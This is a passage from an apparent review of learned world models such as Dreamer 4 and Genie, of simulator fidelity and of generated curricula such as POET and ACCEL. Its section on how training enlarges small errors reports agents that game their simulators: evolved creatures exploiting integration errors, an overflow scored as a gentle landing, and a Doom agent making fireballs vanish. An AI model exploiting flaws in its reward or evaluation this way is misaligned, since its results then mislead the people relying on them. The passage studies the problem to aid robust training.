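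| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, trained on recordings only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, trained to imitate players | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, imitation only, without task instructions | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, imitation only | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data. Its success rate of 0.7% represents seven episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The iron pickaxe results are better evidence that practising in the world model works. Practice raised the success rate for making one from 16.9% to 29.0%, and the agent also made it faster, in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0.

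Task instructions made an even larger difference. Without them, the imitating agent almost never made an iron pickaxe. The researchers had worked out which steps lead to a diamond and in what order, which Dreamer 4 couldn't have done itself. Hafner and colleagues list automatic goal discovery as a direction for future work.

Dreamer 4's 0.7% may look like an improvement on DreamerV3's 0.4%, but the two agents faced quite different problems.

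| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of people's play |
| What the agent sees | 64 × 64 images, plus its inventory and health | 640 × 360 images only |
| Actions | Simplified, with one-step crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| Source of reward | The game, for 12 items | A network trained on events in the recordings |
| Length of a test episode | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
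| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Most internet videos don't include a record of key presses. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained versions of the world model on all the video but only some of the actions. They measured how closely the predicted frames matched real ones, on a scale from 0% for a model trained without actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another.

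In a further test, the model was trained with action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It still reached 76% and 80% in two other regions of the game, which look very different and appeared in its training data only as unlabelled video. This suggests that a world model could learn mostly from unlabelled video, at least within one game where the controls work the same way everywhere.

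### Genie infers the actions as well

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained the first Genie model without any action data. They used videos of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a landscape seen from the side, and filtered more than 200,000 hours of public footage down to 30,000.

A video tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of codes from a list of 1,024, which makes the video much easier to predict.

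A latent action model infers what the player might have done between frames. During training, one network takes the frames so far and the next frame, and encodes the change between them as one of eight codes. A second network must then reconstruct the next frame using only the earlier frames and that code. If a character is standing at the edge of a gap, the earlier frames don't show whether it will jump, so the code is most useful if it carries that information. Over many videos, the eight codes come to represent actions like moving left or jumping, which researchers call latent actions because nobody labelled them.

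A dynamics model predicts the codes of the next frame from the earlier frames and the latent action. It accounts for 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters.

To use Genie, a person supplies a starting image, such as a photograph or sketch, and picks a number from 0 to 7. Genie generates the next frame, and the person picks again. The person must learn by trial and error what each number does, but Bruce and colleagues found that the meanings stayed consistent across images. A smaller model trained on robot videos learned codes for movements such as up, down and left.

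The researchers measured control by comparing two predictions with the real video, one using the inferred action codes and the other using random ones. A larger gap in accuracy means the codes have more effect on the prediction. It doesn't show that a code matches something a player could do, since a code might also capture a change the player didn't cause. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that people can't specify such actions directly. It also describes later extensions of the method, including AdaWorld, whose latent actions can transfer between environments.

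Bruce and colleagues hoped that Genie would eventually generate worlds for training agents. In their main agent experiment, they used Genie's latent action model to label an expert's moves in videos of the game CoinRun, then trained an agent to imitate those moves. With as few as 200 examples linking the latent actions to the game's real controls, the agent did as well as one trained on the expert's true actions. This is good evidence that the latent actions are meaningful, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn in a world Genie generated, because the agent learned from videos of an existing game.

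The first Genie was also too slow, and its memory was too short, for much agent training. It generated about one frame per second and could take only 16 frames into account, or 1.6 seconds of video.

### Later versions of Genie

DeepMind has since released several more versions.

| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | Playable two-dimensional worlds from an image |
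| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Three-dimensional worlds from an image, with keyboard and mouse controls, lasting up to about a minute |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Worlds from a text prompt, in 720p at 24 frames a second, consistent for a few minutes |
| Project Genie | January 2026 | A web prototype for creating and exploring worlds, built on Genie 3 |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Sound and more advanced physics, according to Hadsell and colleagues' announcement |

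Genie 3 was the first version to run in real time, which matters for training as well as for play. An agent that needed 100 million steps, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft, would take more than three years to train at one frame a second but about 48 days at 24 frames a second, and less if several copies ran at once.

DeepMind presented Genie 2 and Genie 3 in announcements with much less technical detail than the first paper, so outsiders can't examine their design as closely. The range of actions also limits what an agent could learn. According to Hafner and colleagues, Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so they couldn't compare it with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft, which needs a full mouse and keyboard.

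### What a Genie world lacks

If someone prompts Genie for a warehouse with a red crate, a loading dock and a locked office, an agent can move around in it and Genie will show the result of each action. But nothing the agent does counts as success or failure. To turn the warehouse into a training task, someone has to add four things. The table shows who supplies each one for Genie and for Dreamer 4.

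| Missing part | In the warehouse | Who supplies it for Genie | Who supplies it for Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move the red crate to the loading dock | The person or program in charge of the agent; in DeepMind's Genie 3 tests, researchers set the goals for the agent SIMA | Researchers, who chose 20 tasks |
| Reward | A point when the crate reaches the dock, perhaps with smaller rewards on the way | Whoever trains the agent has to add it | A network trained on events in the recordings |
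| Success check | Is the whole crate on the dock? | A person, or another model that examines the frames | The real game, where researchers record which items the agent obtains |
| Rule for choosing the next world | If the agent succeeds, put an obstacle in front of the dock | Whoever writes the next prompt | None; the game creates random worlds, and the instructions follow a fixed order |

Dreamer 4 shows one way to fill the second gap. A network can learn to recognise success inside a generated world if it has seen enough labelled examples. But its examples all came from Minecraft, where the game records each item a player crafts, and nobody has a comparable log for crates in an imaginary warehouse. Checking only whether frames fit a planned scene wouldn't solve this, because a frame can fit the plan while the crate is in the wrong place.

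Methods such as OMNI or Sampling for Learnability could in principle be used to choose the next world. These methods rely on the agent's success rate over repeated attempts at the same task, but "the same task" is harder to define in a Genie world. POET can rebuild a course exactly from its stored seed, whereas Genie generates its world frame by frame, and the first version picked each frame partly at random from its predictions.

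Suppose the agent's goal is to find a key in the locked office. The prompt doesn't mention a key, so Genie may generate one on some attempts and an empty desk on others. If the agent succeeds in five attempts out of ten, it may have half learned how to search a room, or it may search perfectly and find a key only when Genie generates one. The learnability score would be 0.25 either way, but in the second case, as with the coin toss, the agent has nothing left to learn.

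## How faithful the simulator must be

Simulator fidelity is how closely a simulated world matches the world where the agent will use its skill. A key that exists on some attempts and not on others is a fault of fidelity. Every simulator differs from reality, but many of the differences are harmless. A robot learning to push crates can practise in a simulated warehouse whose walls are the wrong colour, but the friction between crate and floor must be roughly right.

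How faithful a simulator must be therefore depends on its purpose. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which concerns world models for testing robot policies, argues that the simulated world must preserve how the policies rank, how often each one succeeds and what risks it runs, and that plausible images alone aren't enough.

### Four kinds of fidelity

A simulator can be faithful in one way and poor in others:

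- **Visual realism** means that the images look right. Project Genie, the web prototype built on Genie 3, can generate lifelike scenes. But Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, warn that its worlds don't always follow real physics and that characters can be hard to control. The prototype also stops after 60 seconds.
- **Correct physics** means that objects move, fall and collide as real ones do. The school formula for the height of a dropped ball is accurate if air resistance is small. It produces no images, accepts no actions and covers a single fall.
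- **Correct response to actions** means that an action changes the world as it should. In Oasis, the imitation of Minecraft mentioned earlier, players can look around freely. But Willison (2024) noticed that looking straight up or down made the model forget the place and create a new one. Its world of blocks also has neither realistic images nor realistic physics.
- **Consistency over time** means that things stay as they were unless something changes them. Imagine a crude three-dimensional model of a warehouse, with grey boxes for crates. Every box is still there when the agent returns, but it doesn't look like a crate and doesn't move when pushed.

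POET's walker doesn't need realistic visuals because it receives distances and joint angles instead of images. For an agent searching a building for a key, a consistent simulator matters more than exact friction.

### How training enlarges small errors

A simulator can be accurate almost everywhere and still teach the wrong skill. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so the agent learns to seek out situations where the simulator's errors raise its reward and to avoid those where they lower it. The errors that shape the final policy are therefore mostly the ones that raise reward.

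Selection alone can produce a large gap between simulated and real performance. Suppose 1,000 policies would all score 100 in reality, and the simulator's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The policy that scores highest in the simulator will score about 132 there, but still only 100 in reality. Training can widen the gap further because it builds on each lucky result instead of choosing from a fixed list.

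*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who evolve simulated creatures and programs. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve swimmers in a simulator that calculated motion in small time steps. The method was accurate for ordinary movements but built up errors in fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

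A later simulator, for soft robots, saved computation by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and became zero, which the simulator scored as a gentle landing.

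Researchers can usually patch such a fault once they find it, but the next search may find another. William Punch and a group of physicists used a search algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists fixed their model, the algorithm found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. The collection shows that many kinds of simulator have exploitable errors, but it can't show how common they are because Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions. These exploits were also absurd enough for people to notice, while a robot that relied on slightly wrong simulated friction would be harder to catch.

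Learned worlds have the same weakness. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives. The model had learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed, neither of which works in the real game. They explained that such a policy usually takes the agent into situations unlike the model's training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The agent also had access to the model's internal state, which made the tricks easier to find.

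Robotics researchers still face this problem. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes how false predictions in a world model become false learning signals, so the policy exploits the model's biases instead of learning actions that work in reality. Its method reduces the influence of stretches where the predictions are badly wrong. Another system, WoVR, starts its practice runs from keyframes so that errors have less time to build up, and keeps training the world model alongside the policy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that describes WoVR, cautions that checking imagined experience doesn't by itself show that the policy does better in reality.

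A theoretical result suggests that no amount of patching will remove the problem completely. Let J_real(π) be a policy's expected return in the real environment and J_sim(π) its expected return in the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls the simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

Anyone who chose between these two policies by their simulated scores would pick the worse one. When the paper considers all policies, including those that change over time, such a pair always exists unless one of the two worlds gives every policy the same value or both worlds rank all policies in the same order. Similar results hold for other large sets of policies, and even a finite list is not guaranteed to be free of such pairs.

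The theorem doesn't establish how much worse the wrong choice would be, or that training would find it. A simulator could rank two nearly equal policies in the wrong order and still be very useful. The paper also defines a relaxed form of exploitation and derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which an agent can avoid such exploitation.

### Varied worlds can still teach robust skills

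An agent may still learn a sound skill in an imperfect simulator if the imperfections keep changing. Domain randomisation can vary the layout of a level and physical settings such as friction, weight and lighting. A trick that depends on one friction value then fails in most episodes, so training favours behaviour that works across the whole range.

Ha and Schmidhuber varied their model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. They trained an agent at each temperature and measured its average score over 100 episodes of the real game.

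| Temperature | Score in the learned world | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures scored nearly perfectly in the learned world but slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scored 210. At 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent had no reason to learn to dodge. Higher temperatures made such faults harder to exploit. At 1.15, the learned world was harder than the real game, and the agent did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the learned world was so difficult that the agent learned less, although its scores in the real game varied less.

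This is good evidence that added randomness can help, but it comes from one game, and the randomness was noise in each prediction, not a new set of physical settings for each episode. Domain randomisation also depends on several conditions:

- The range has to include the real world, or come close to it. Practice with slippery floors may not prepare a robot for carpet.
- The exploit has to fail in some of the variations. If every version of the soft-robot simulator lets cells sink into the ground, varying their weight may leave the trick intact.
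- The task has to remain learnable.
- Someone has to choose the range, preferably by testing in the real environment. The scores in the learned world would have pointed Ha and Schmidhuber to a temperature of 0.10, the setting with the worst real score.

### How errors compound

Small errors also add up over time. Suppose each predicted step stays acceptable with probability 0.99. The chance that all 100 steps of a sequence stay acceptable is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 15 steps, the length of DreamerV3's imagined sequences, it is 86%.

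At 24 frames a second, one minute in Genie 3 takes 1,440 frames. If each frame had a 0.99 probability of being acceptable, only about one sequence in two million would stay acceptable for the full minute. For half of the sequences to last that long, the probability would have to be about 0.9995, or one bad frame in roughly 2,000.

These figures assume that the steps are independent, so that earlier steps don't affect whether a later one is acceptable. Real errors are rarely independent. Genie generates each frame from its own earlier frames, so small errors can accumulate until a later frame becomes unacceptable. Fewer than 37% of sequences might then last 100 steps. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this accumulation is why generating an environment frame by frame is generally harder than generating an entire video.

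Errors can also cluster in a few sequences, which leaves more sequences free of errors than if they were spread evenly. If 1% of sequences were wrong at every step and the others were never wrong, 99% of steps would be acceptable on average, and so would 99% of whole sequences. The error rate also depends on the policy, which determines which situations come up, and training may steer the policy towards situations where the model is often wrong.

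### Genie 3's limits and what Genie 4 changed

DeepMind published a list of limitations with each of the last two versions of Genie.

| Limitation of Genie 3 (August 2025) | In Genie 4's list (October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Agents can perform only a narrow range of actions themselves | No longer listed |
| Interactions between several independent agents are hard to simulate accurately | Still listed, and now mentions users as well |
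| Real places lack perfect geographic accuracy | Still listed |
| Text is often legible only if the prompt includes it | Still listed |
| Interaction lasts a few minutes, not hours | Still a few minutes |

The missing entry suggests that DeepMind has widened the range of actions, but it doesn't show that those actions have the right effects. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that between the two releases, Google announced that Project Genie would include real locations from Street View. Genie 4's list still mentions real places, so starting from photographs of a street hasn't made the simulated street fully accurate.

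DeepMind's product page for Genie 4 lists two more limitations. Audio isn't always accurate, and objects and visual details can drift. The drift is more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex edits or when someone moves around the scene.

Consistency has improved from a low starting point. Most of the examples in *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) lasted only 10 to 20 seconds. In one outtake, a ghost appeared in a garden while the player did nothing.

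DeepMind described Genie 3 as largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. But TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, which covers a Google talk at a game developers' conference, reports that scenes break down after about a minute. The Indian Express puts Genie 4's limit at two minutes, which would still be far too short for a task like finding a diamond in Minecraft.

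### Success in a learned world and outside it

Researchers can test a learned world by running the same policies in it and in the real or reference environment. They usually report the Pearson correlation between the two sets of success rates. The correlation is close to 1 if policies that do well in one environment also do well in the other, and the gaps between their success rates are roughly proportional across the two.

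Success rates in a learned world can correlate perfectly with real success rates and still be wrong. Suppose three robot policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, and 50%, 70% and 90% of the time in the learned world. The correlation is 1, but the learned world overstates every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points.

Three recent studies found high correlations:

- *RoboScape* (2025) compared its world model with a reference simulator on one lifting task, with 100 runs in each. The correlation was 0.953.
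- *PlayWorld* (2026) compared policies with different designs and training on several tasks, using 20 real runs and 50 simulated runs for each policy. The correlation was 0.877.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six general-purpose robot policies on the same 90 sessions each. GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos, and the correlation with real success rates was 0.983.

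*RoboScape*'s policies were all one policy saved at different stages of training. Early and late versions probably differ a lot, which makes them easier to rank than several good policies. Still, the test wasn't trivial, since two other world models did poorly on it.

*PlayWorld* is a broader test, but 20 real runs give only a rough success rate. A policy that succeeds half the time could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. This noise may have lowered the correlation.

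The highest of the three figures comes from the easiest kind of test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received the opening observation and the policy's recorded actions, so the policy never saw or reacted to the predicted images. In training, a false image can lead the agent to a different action, and the next prediction then starts from a situation that would never have arisen. The sample of six policies is also small, and by a standard calculation the underlying correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.85.

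*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found a gap like the one in the invented example. Both world models it tested tended to make tasks easier than they were in reality, though the sample was small, with 5 real and 11 simulated runs for each task and policy. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model preserved the ranking of policies and reproduced arm movements well, but had difficulty simulating object interaction realistically. This is a serious weakness for manipulation tasks, where success often depends on what happens at the moment of contact.

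Good correlations don't show that a world is safe to train in. The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that these correlations depend on which policies researchers test. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may give wrong results for one that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the model, and training tends to produce such policies. Dreamer 4's result is more relevant to training, because practice in its learned world led to more iron pickaxes in the real game.

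### Hand-written, generated and learned worlds

The choice of simulator affects more than fidelity. The table compares the three main options.

| | Hand-written simulator | Code from a language model | Learned world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Skilled work for each new domain, then cheap to run | Less human work, but many model calls, repairs and discarded failures | Large amounts of data and computation for training, then more computation for every step |
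| Speed | Often very fast, with thousands of levels in parallel | As fast as the engine or software it runs on | 21 frames a second for Dreamer 4 and 24 for Genie 3; models that skip the images can be much faster |
| Range | What the designers included | What the underlying engine or software allows | Wide if the training data is varied, but scenes may hold together only for minutes |
| Checkability | Programs can read exact positions and rebuild a level from its seed | The same access, but the code may not match the description | No stored object positions in Genie, so a person or another model has to examine the frames |

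*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that learned worlds can run faster than many traditional environments by using deep-learning software. This applies most clearly to compact models like Ha and Schmidhuber's, which predict short codes instead of full images.

A simulator can be unfaithful even when people can inspect its code. Quevedo and colleagues say that hand-made simulations often predict real robot performance poorly. An engineer can read the friction value in the code but has to measure the real floor to check it.

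Some systems combine the approaches. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates what a self-driving car's sensors would detect, while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, handles traffic and physics. According to Punto Informatico's *Genie 4 di Google porta suoni e fotorealismo nelle simulazioni*, Google's Tejas Kulkarni expects more hybrids, with Gemini writing code and text that Genie uses for its simulations.

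A hybrid could make the warehouse task easier to check. The conventional simulator would store the crate's position, so a program could check whether the crate had reached the loading dock, and the learned model would supply only the images. The images would still have to match the stored positions. If the model drew the crate a metre from its stored position, an agent steering by the images would miss it.

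## Whether generated curricula produce new capability

Even in a faithful simulator, a generated curriculum is worth using only if it produces new capability, meaning that the agent succeeds on held-out tasks it would fail after training on a simpler curriculum with the same amount of computation. Researchers choose these test tasks in advance and don't use them for training or for choosing the curriculum. The simpler curriculum might be the target task alone, a stream of random levels, or a series of steps that a person designed.

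### Results that look like new capability

An agent can solve more tasks without gaining a new skill. A walker that can cross one gentle hill can probably cross a hundred slightly different ones, so a generator that produces such hills will raise the number of tasks solved. A wide variety of generated tasks isn't enough to show new capability either, because it doesn't show what the agent can do in other environments.

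Faster learning is hard to tell apart from new capability. Suppose an agent reaches a 60% success rate after 100 hours on a generated curriculum, but only 30% on a simple one. If the simple curriculum also gets the agent to 60% after 200 hours, the generated curriculum saved time. If the agent is still at 30% after 1,000 hours on the simple curriculum, the generated one probably made the skill learnable. A test that stops at 100 hours can't distinguish these cases, so a good comparison also continues training on the simple curriculum until the agent stops improving.

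The choice of test tasks matters as much as the budget. Jiang and colleagues define generality relative to a set of tasks. By their definition, model A is more general than model B if A passes a threshold on more of the tasks and at least matches B on all the others where B passes. Without a fixed set, each algorithm's supporters could pick tasks on which it wins.

### Training directly on POET's courses

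Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch using evolution strategies (ES), as POET does. They made five attempts per course, each lasting up to 16,000 ES steps, twice as many as an earlier researcher had used in this simulation. The pass mark was again 230.

| Course | Best score in five direct attempts | Solved by POET's walker |
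|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | Yes |
| Rough ground | 39.6 | Yes |
| High stumps | 13.6 | Yes |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 | Yes |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 | Yes |

None of the direct attempts came close. The walkers stopped in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. ES can train good walkers on the standard hard version of this simulation, so it isn't simply too weak for walking, although the obstacles there are much smaller.

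Direct training gives the walker nothing easier to practise on first, so its failure is good evidence that these courses need some kind of curriculum. But a person might have been able to design one.

### A gradual curriculum with the same budget

Wang and colleagues therefore built a gradual curriculum for each of 18 further courses, six from each of three POET runs. The walker starts on flat ground. Whenever it scores 200, the score at which a POET course may reproduce, it moves to a slightly harder course, in which each obstacle setting has an equal chance of staying the same or moving one mutation step closer to the target.

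The walker had five attempts at each target. Every attempt could use as many ES steps as POET had spent on the target and its direct line of ancestors, with transfers taken into account. The researchers then measured how far the closest course it solved was from the target:

d = (1/√5) × ‖(e_target − e_solved) / e_max‖

Here e lists five settings: the roughness, and the lower and upper limits for gaps and stumps. The distance is 0 if the walker solved the target, and 1 between flat ground and a course with every setting at its maximum. If a walker solved a course like the target except that its widest gaps were 4 instead of 6, that setting would differ by 2 out of a maximum of 8, or 0.25, and the distance would be 0.25/√5, or about 0.11.

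The gradual curriculum often solved courses that met one of the three criteria for difficulty (high stumps, wide gaps and rough ground). It failed on courses that met two or three, and the distance to the target grew significantly with each level of difficulty (p < 0.01).

This is a much better control than direct training, because it succeeds on easier courses and has a comparable budget. But it is only one kind of gradual curriculum, in which the walker follows a single path, never returns to an easier course and never practises on a mixture of courses. A better design might have got further.

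Wang and colleagues attribute POET's advantage to its many parallel paths and the transfers between them. To test the role of transfers, they ran POET three more times without them. These runs solved no courses that met all three criteria, and their solved courses covered less of the range of possible settings. Transfers helped POET, but they also require computation, so if both versions ran for the same number of iterations, the version with transfers used more computation.

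### A second test with two optimisers

For Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on terrain generated by small neural networks. They sorted the solved courses from each of five runs by when POET solved them. From each run they took the course with the lowest initial score in the first 10%, another from around the middle and another from the last 10%, which gave 15 targets. They used a low initial score as a sign of difficulty.

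They trained walkers on each target both directly and with a gradual curriculum, which multiplied the height of the ground by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, so that flat ground slowly turned into the target. They used both ES and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with each approach and made five attempts per combination, for a total of 300 training runs.

The budget again matched what POET had used on the target and its ancestors, this time counted in simulated time steps and including attempts to transfer walkers into those courses. The researchers tuned PPO's settings on three of the target courses, so the tuning, if anything, favoured the controls.

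The controls could solve early courses, and PPO also solved some from the middle of the runs. On the late courses, both direct training and the gradual curriculum did significantly worse than POET (p < 0.01). The evidence for the middle courses is less clear. The main text reports that both controls did significantly worse there too, but the appendix reports that the gradual curriculum did significantly worse only on late courses.

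Using PPO answers the objection that the walkers in the first experiment failed only because ES is prone to getting stuck. The new terrain also makes it less likely that the result depended on a particular set of stumps and gaps.

### Targets that POET had already solved

Both experiments are flawed because Wang and colleagues drew every target from the courses POET had solved, which guaranteed POET a 100% success rate on the targets before the comparison began.

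Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and each solves a random 30 of the same 100 courses. If a researcher draws 15 targets from the first algorithm's successes, the first algorithm solves all 15 and the second solves only about four or five. Drawing the targets from the second algorithm's successes would reverse the result. A significance test doesn't correct this bias, because it treats the choice of targets as fixed.

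This bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An algorithm with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time, yet direct training on the first five courses never came close to a passing score. These repeated failures are good evidence that direct training can't reliably solve those courses.

POET's reliability is unknown because each target course came from a single run. Another run might never produce the same course, or might produce it and fail to solve it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. They explain that they picked targets afterwards because an algorithm without a specific goal is hard to test any other way.

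The budget also favours POET because it covers only the line of courses that led to the target, not the rest of the run. In the original experiments, POET trained up to 20 walkers for up to 25,200 iterations, which is up to 504,000 ES steps, not counting transfers. POET had to run the other branches because there was no way to tell in advance which ones would matter. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to collect many skills, since those branches produced solutions too, but it is misleading for someone who needs one particular skill.

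The targets were not held out either. POET's walker had trained on the same course it was tested on, with the same ground, and Enhanced POET's walkers mostly did poorly on one another's courses. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than new capability, namely that POET solved some of its own training courses that simpler training, with a similar budget per course, did not.

A symmetrical test would treat both algorithms the same way:

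1. Before training, an independent researcher draws target courses at random from the full range of settings. To exclude impossible courses, the researcher keeps those that at least one of several methods can solve with a very large budget.
2. POET and the simpler curriculum each receive the same total number of simulated steps, including abandoned branches and failed transfers.
3. Both run several times with different random seeds.
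4. The finished walkers attempt the targets without further training. If POET may choose a different walker for each target, it does so on practice courses with similar settings, and the control may keep several walkers too.

A less demanding version would keep the original design but draw half the targets from courses that the controls solved. If POET did well on those while the controls failed on the targets taken from POET, the case for POET would be much stronger.

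### ACCEL trains one walker instead of many

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, challenged the idea that hard courses require a population of specialists. Their algorithm, ACCEL, mutates courses much as POET does, but it trains a single agent on all of them:

1. ACCEL starts with very simple levels, such as an empty room or nearly flat ground, and stores those with a high estimated regret.
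2. The agent trains on a stored level.
3. ACCEL makes a few random edits to that level. In a maze it adds or removes blocks or moves the goal. On an obstacle course it raises or lowers settings such as stump height.
4. The agent attempts the edited level without learning from it. ACCEL stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough.

Editing levels works if regret changes smoothly, so that a small edit to a useful level usually produces another useful level. ACCEL needs neither a novelty score nor a fixed range of acceptable scores, such as POET's 50 to 300. Like many versions of prioritised level replay (PLR), it estimates regret with positive value loss.

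The researchers first trained agents in mazes of 15 by 15 squares and tested them on 12 other mazes. ACCEL's agents solved 90% on average, compared with 71% for PLR, which doesn't edit its levels, and 62% for random levels alone. The researchers had also used three of the 12 mazes to choose the algorithms' settings, but this overlap doesn't explain ACCEL's lead, since the averages on the other nine were 91% for ACCEL and 72% for PLR.

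On mazes of 51 by 51 squares, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's 25%. On mazes of 101 by 101, the rates fell to 8% and 4%. The agents that solved the 51-by-51 mazes roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that works in any maze of that type. Wall-following is a good example of a skill that carries over to much larger tasks, though PLR's agents also solved some of these mazes.

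When a further experiment replaced the edited levels with the same number of extra random ones, average success fell from 79% to 58%, so the edits themselves helped. But ACCEL's lead in mazes may depend on the details of the setup, because most methods performed about equally on hand-made mazes in the later comparison by Rutherford and colleagues.

### How ACCEL compares with POET

The walking experiments are closer to POET's. ACCEL's researchers trained agents on the five settings POET had used and tested them on six kinds of course. The table shows how often agents finished, averaged over ten training runs. ALP-GMM, another curriculum method, chooses settings according to the agent's recent performance.

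| Test course | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs, which never appeared in training | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Standard hard course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| New courses meeting all three of POET's criteria | 1% | 2% | 12% |

The last row comes closest to the standard for new capability. The researchers drew new settings for each of 1,000 episodes, and every method received the same number of learning updates. In a similar experiment with eight settings, ACCEL used only about 6% more simulated steps than PLR. The 12% success rate is low, but some of these courses may be impossible to cross. The results don't show whether PLR would have caught up with more training.

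Much of ACCEL's advantage on obstacle courses came from the researchers' decision to start with easy courses. In the experiment with eight settings, PLR averaged 103 across the tests. ACCEL averaged 141 when it started from random courses and 203 when it started from easy ones. Editing therefore accounted for about 38 points of the improvement over PLR, and the easy start for about 62.

An agent of the same kind as ACCEL's scored 239 on the standard hard course after training directly on it for a billion steps. ACCEL's agents averaged 236 after about two billion steps of varied training, so on that course the generated curriculum achieved nothing that direct training couldn't. Its likely benefit was breadth, since ACCEL's agents also coped with other courses, but the ACCEL paper doesn't report the directly trained agent's scores on those.

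The comparison with POET is less direct because the researchers didn't rerun it. They recreated the settings of six very hard courses from POET's published charts and gave each of their ten agents 100 attempts at each course. Average success ranged from 0% to 12%, with a mean of 3% across the six. Nine of the ten agents solved at least one course at least once.

This test favours POET as heavily as POET's own experiments did. Each POET walker had trained on one fixed course, whereas ACCEL's agents faced new terrain, generated from the same settings, on every attempt. The researchers note that a single POET walker may not be able to solve more than one of the six.

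ACCEL needed far less simulation than POET. Its researchers report using under 0.05% of POET's steps in their introduction, but under 0.5% in their results. A rough calculation supports the larger figure. With 20 walkers, 25,200 iterations, 512 trial runs per ES step and 2,000 time steps per trial, POET would use about 516 billion steps. ACCEL's 2.07 billion steps are 0.4% of that. Counting transfers would raise the POET estimate, while allowing for fewer walkers or shorter trials would lower it. The ACCEL agents in the direct comparison also trained for longer, about 3.5 billion steps at the same rate, or 0.7% of the POET estimate.

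ACCEL needs less training than POET partly because it trains one agent instead of many, and partly because its agents learn with PPO, whereas POET's ES makes 512 trial runs for a single update. A version of POET that used PPO would help separate the effect of the population from the effect of the learning method.

ACCEL's results are strong evidence that one agent can learn a broad range of walking skills from mutated levels, without a population of agents, but weaker evidence that specialists are unnecessary on the hardest courses. The ACCEL paper acknowledges that POET's specialists may solve challenges that ACCEL's agent can't. Under Jiang and colleagues' definition, a generalist that fails even one course a specialist can solve is not more general than that specialist, provided the comparison includes that course and both agents.

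### Generalists in very large task spaces

Stumps and gaps allow only a limited range of tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind built XLand, a much larger space of tasks, which they described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Its tasks take place in three-dimensional worlds with up to three players, who can carry objects, freeze them or temporarily remove one another from the game.

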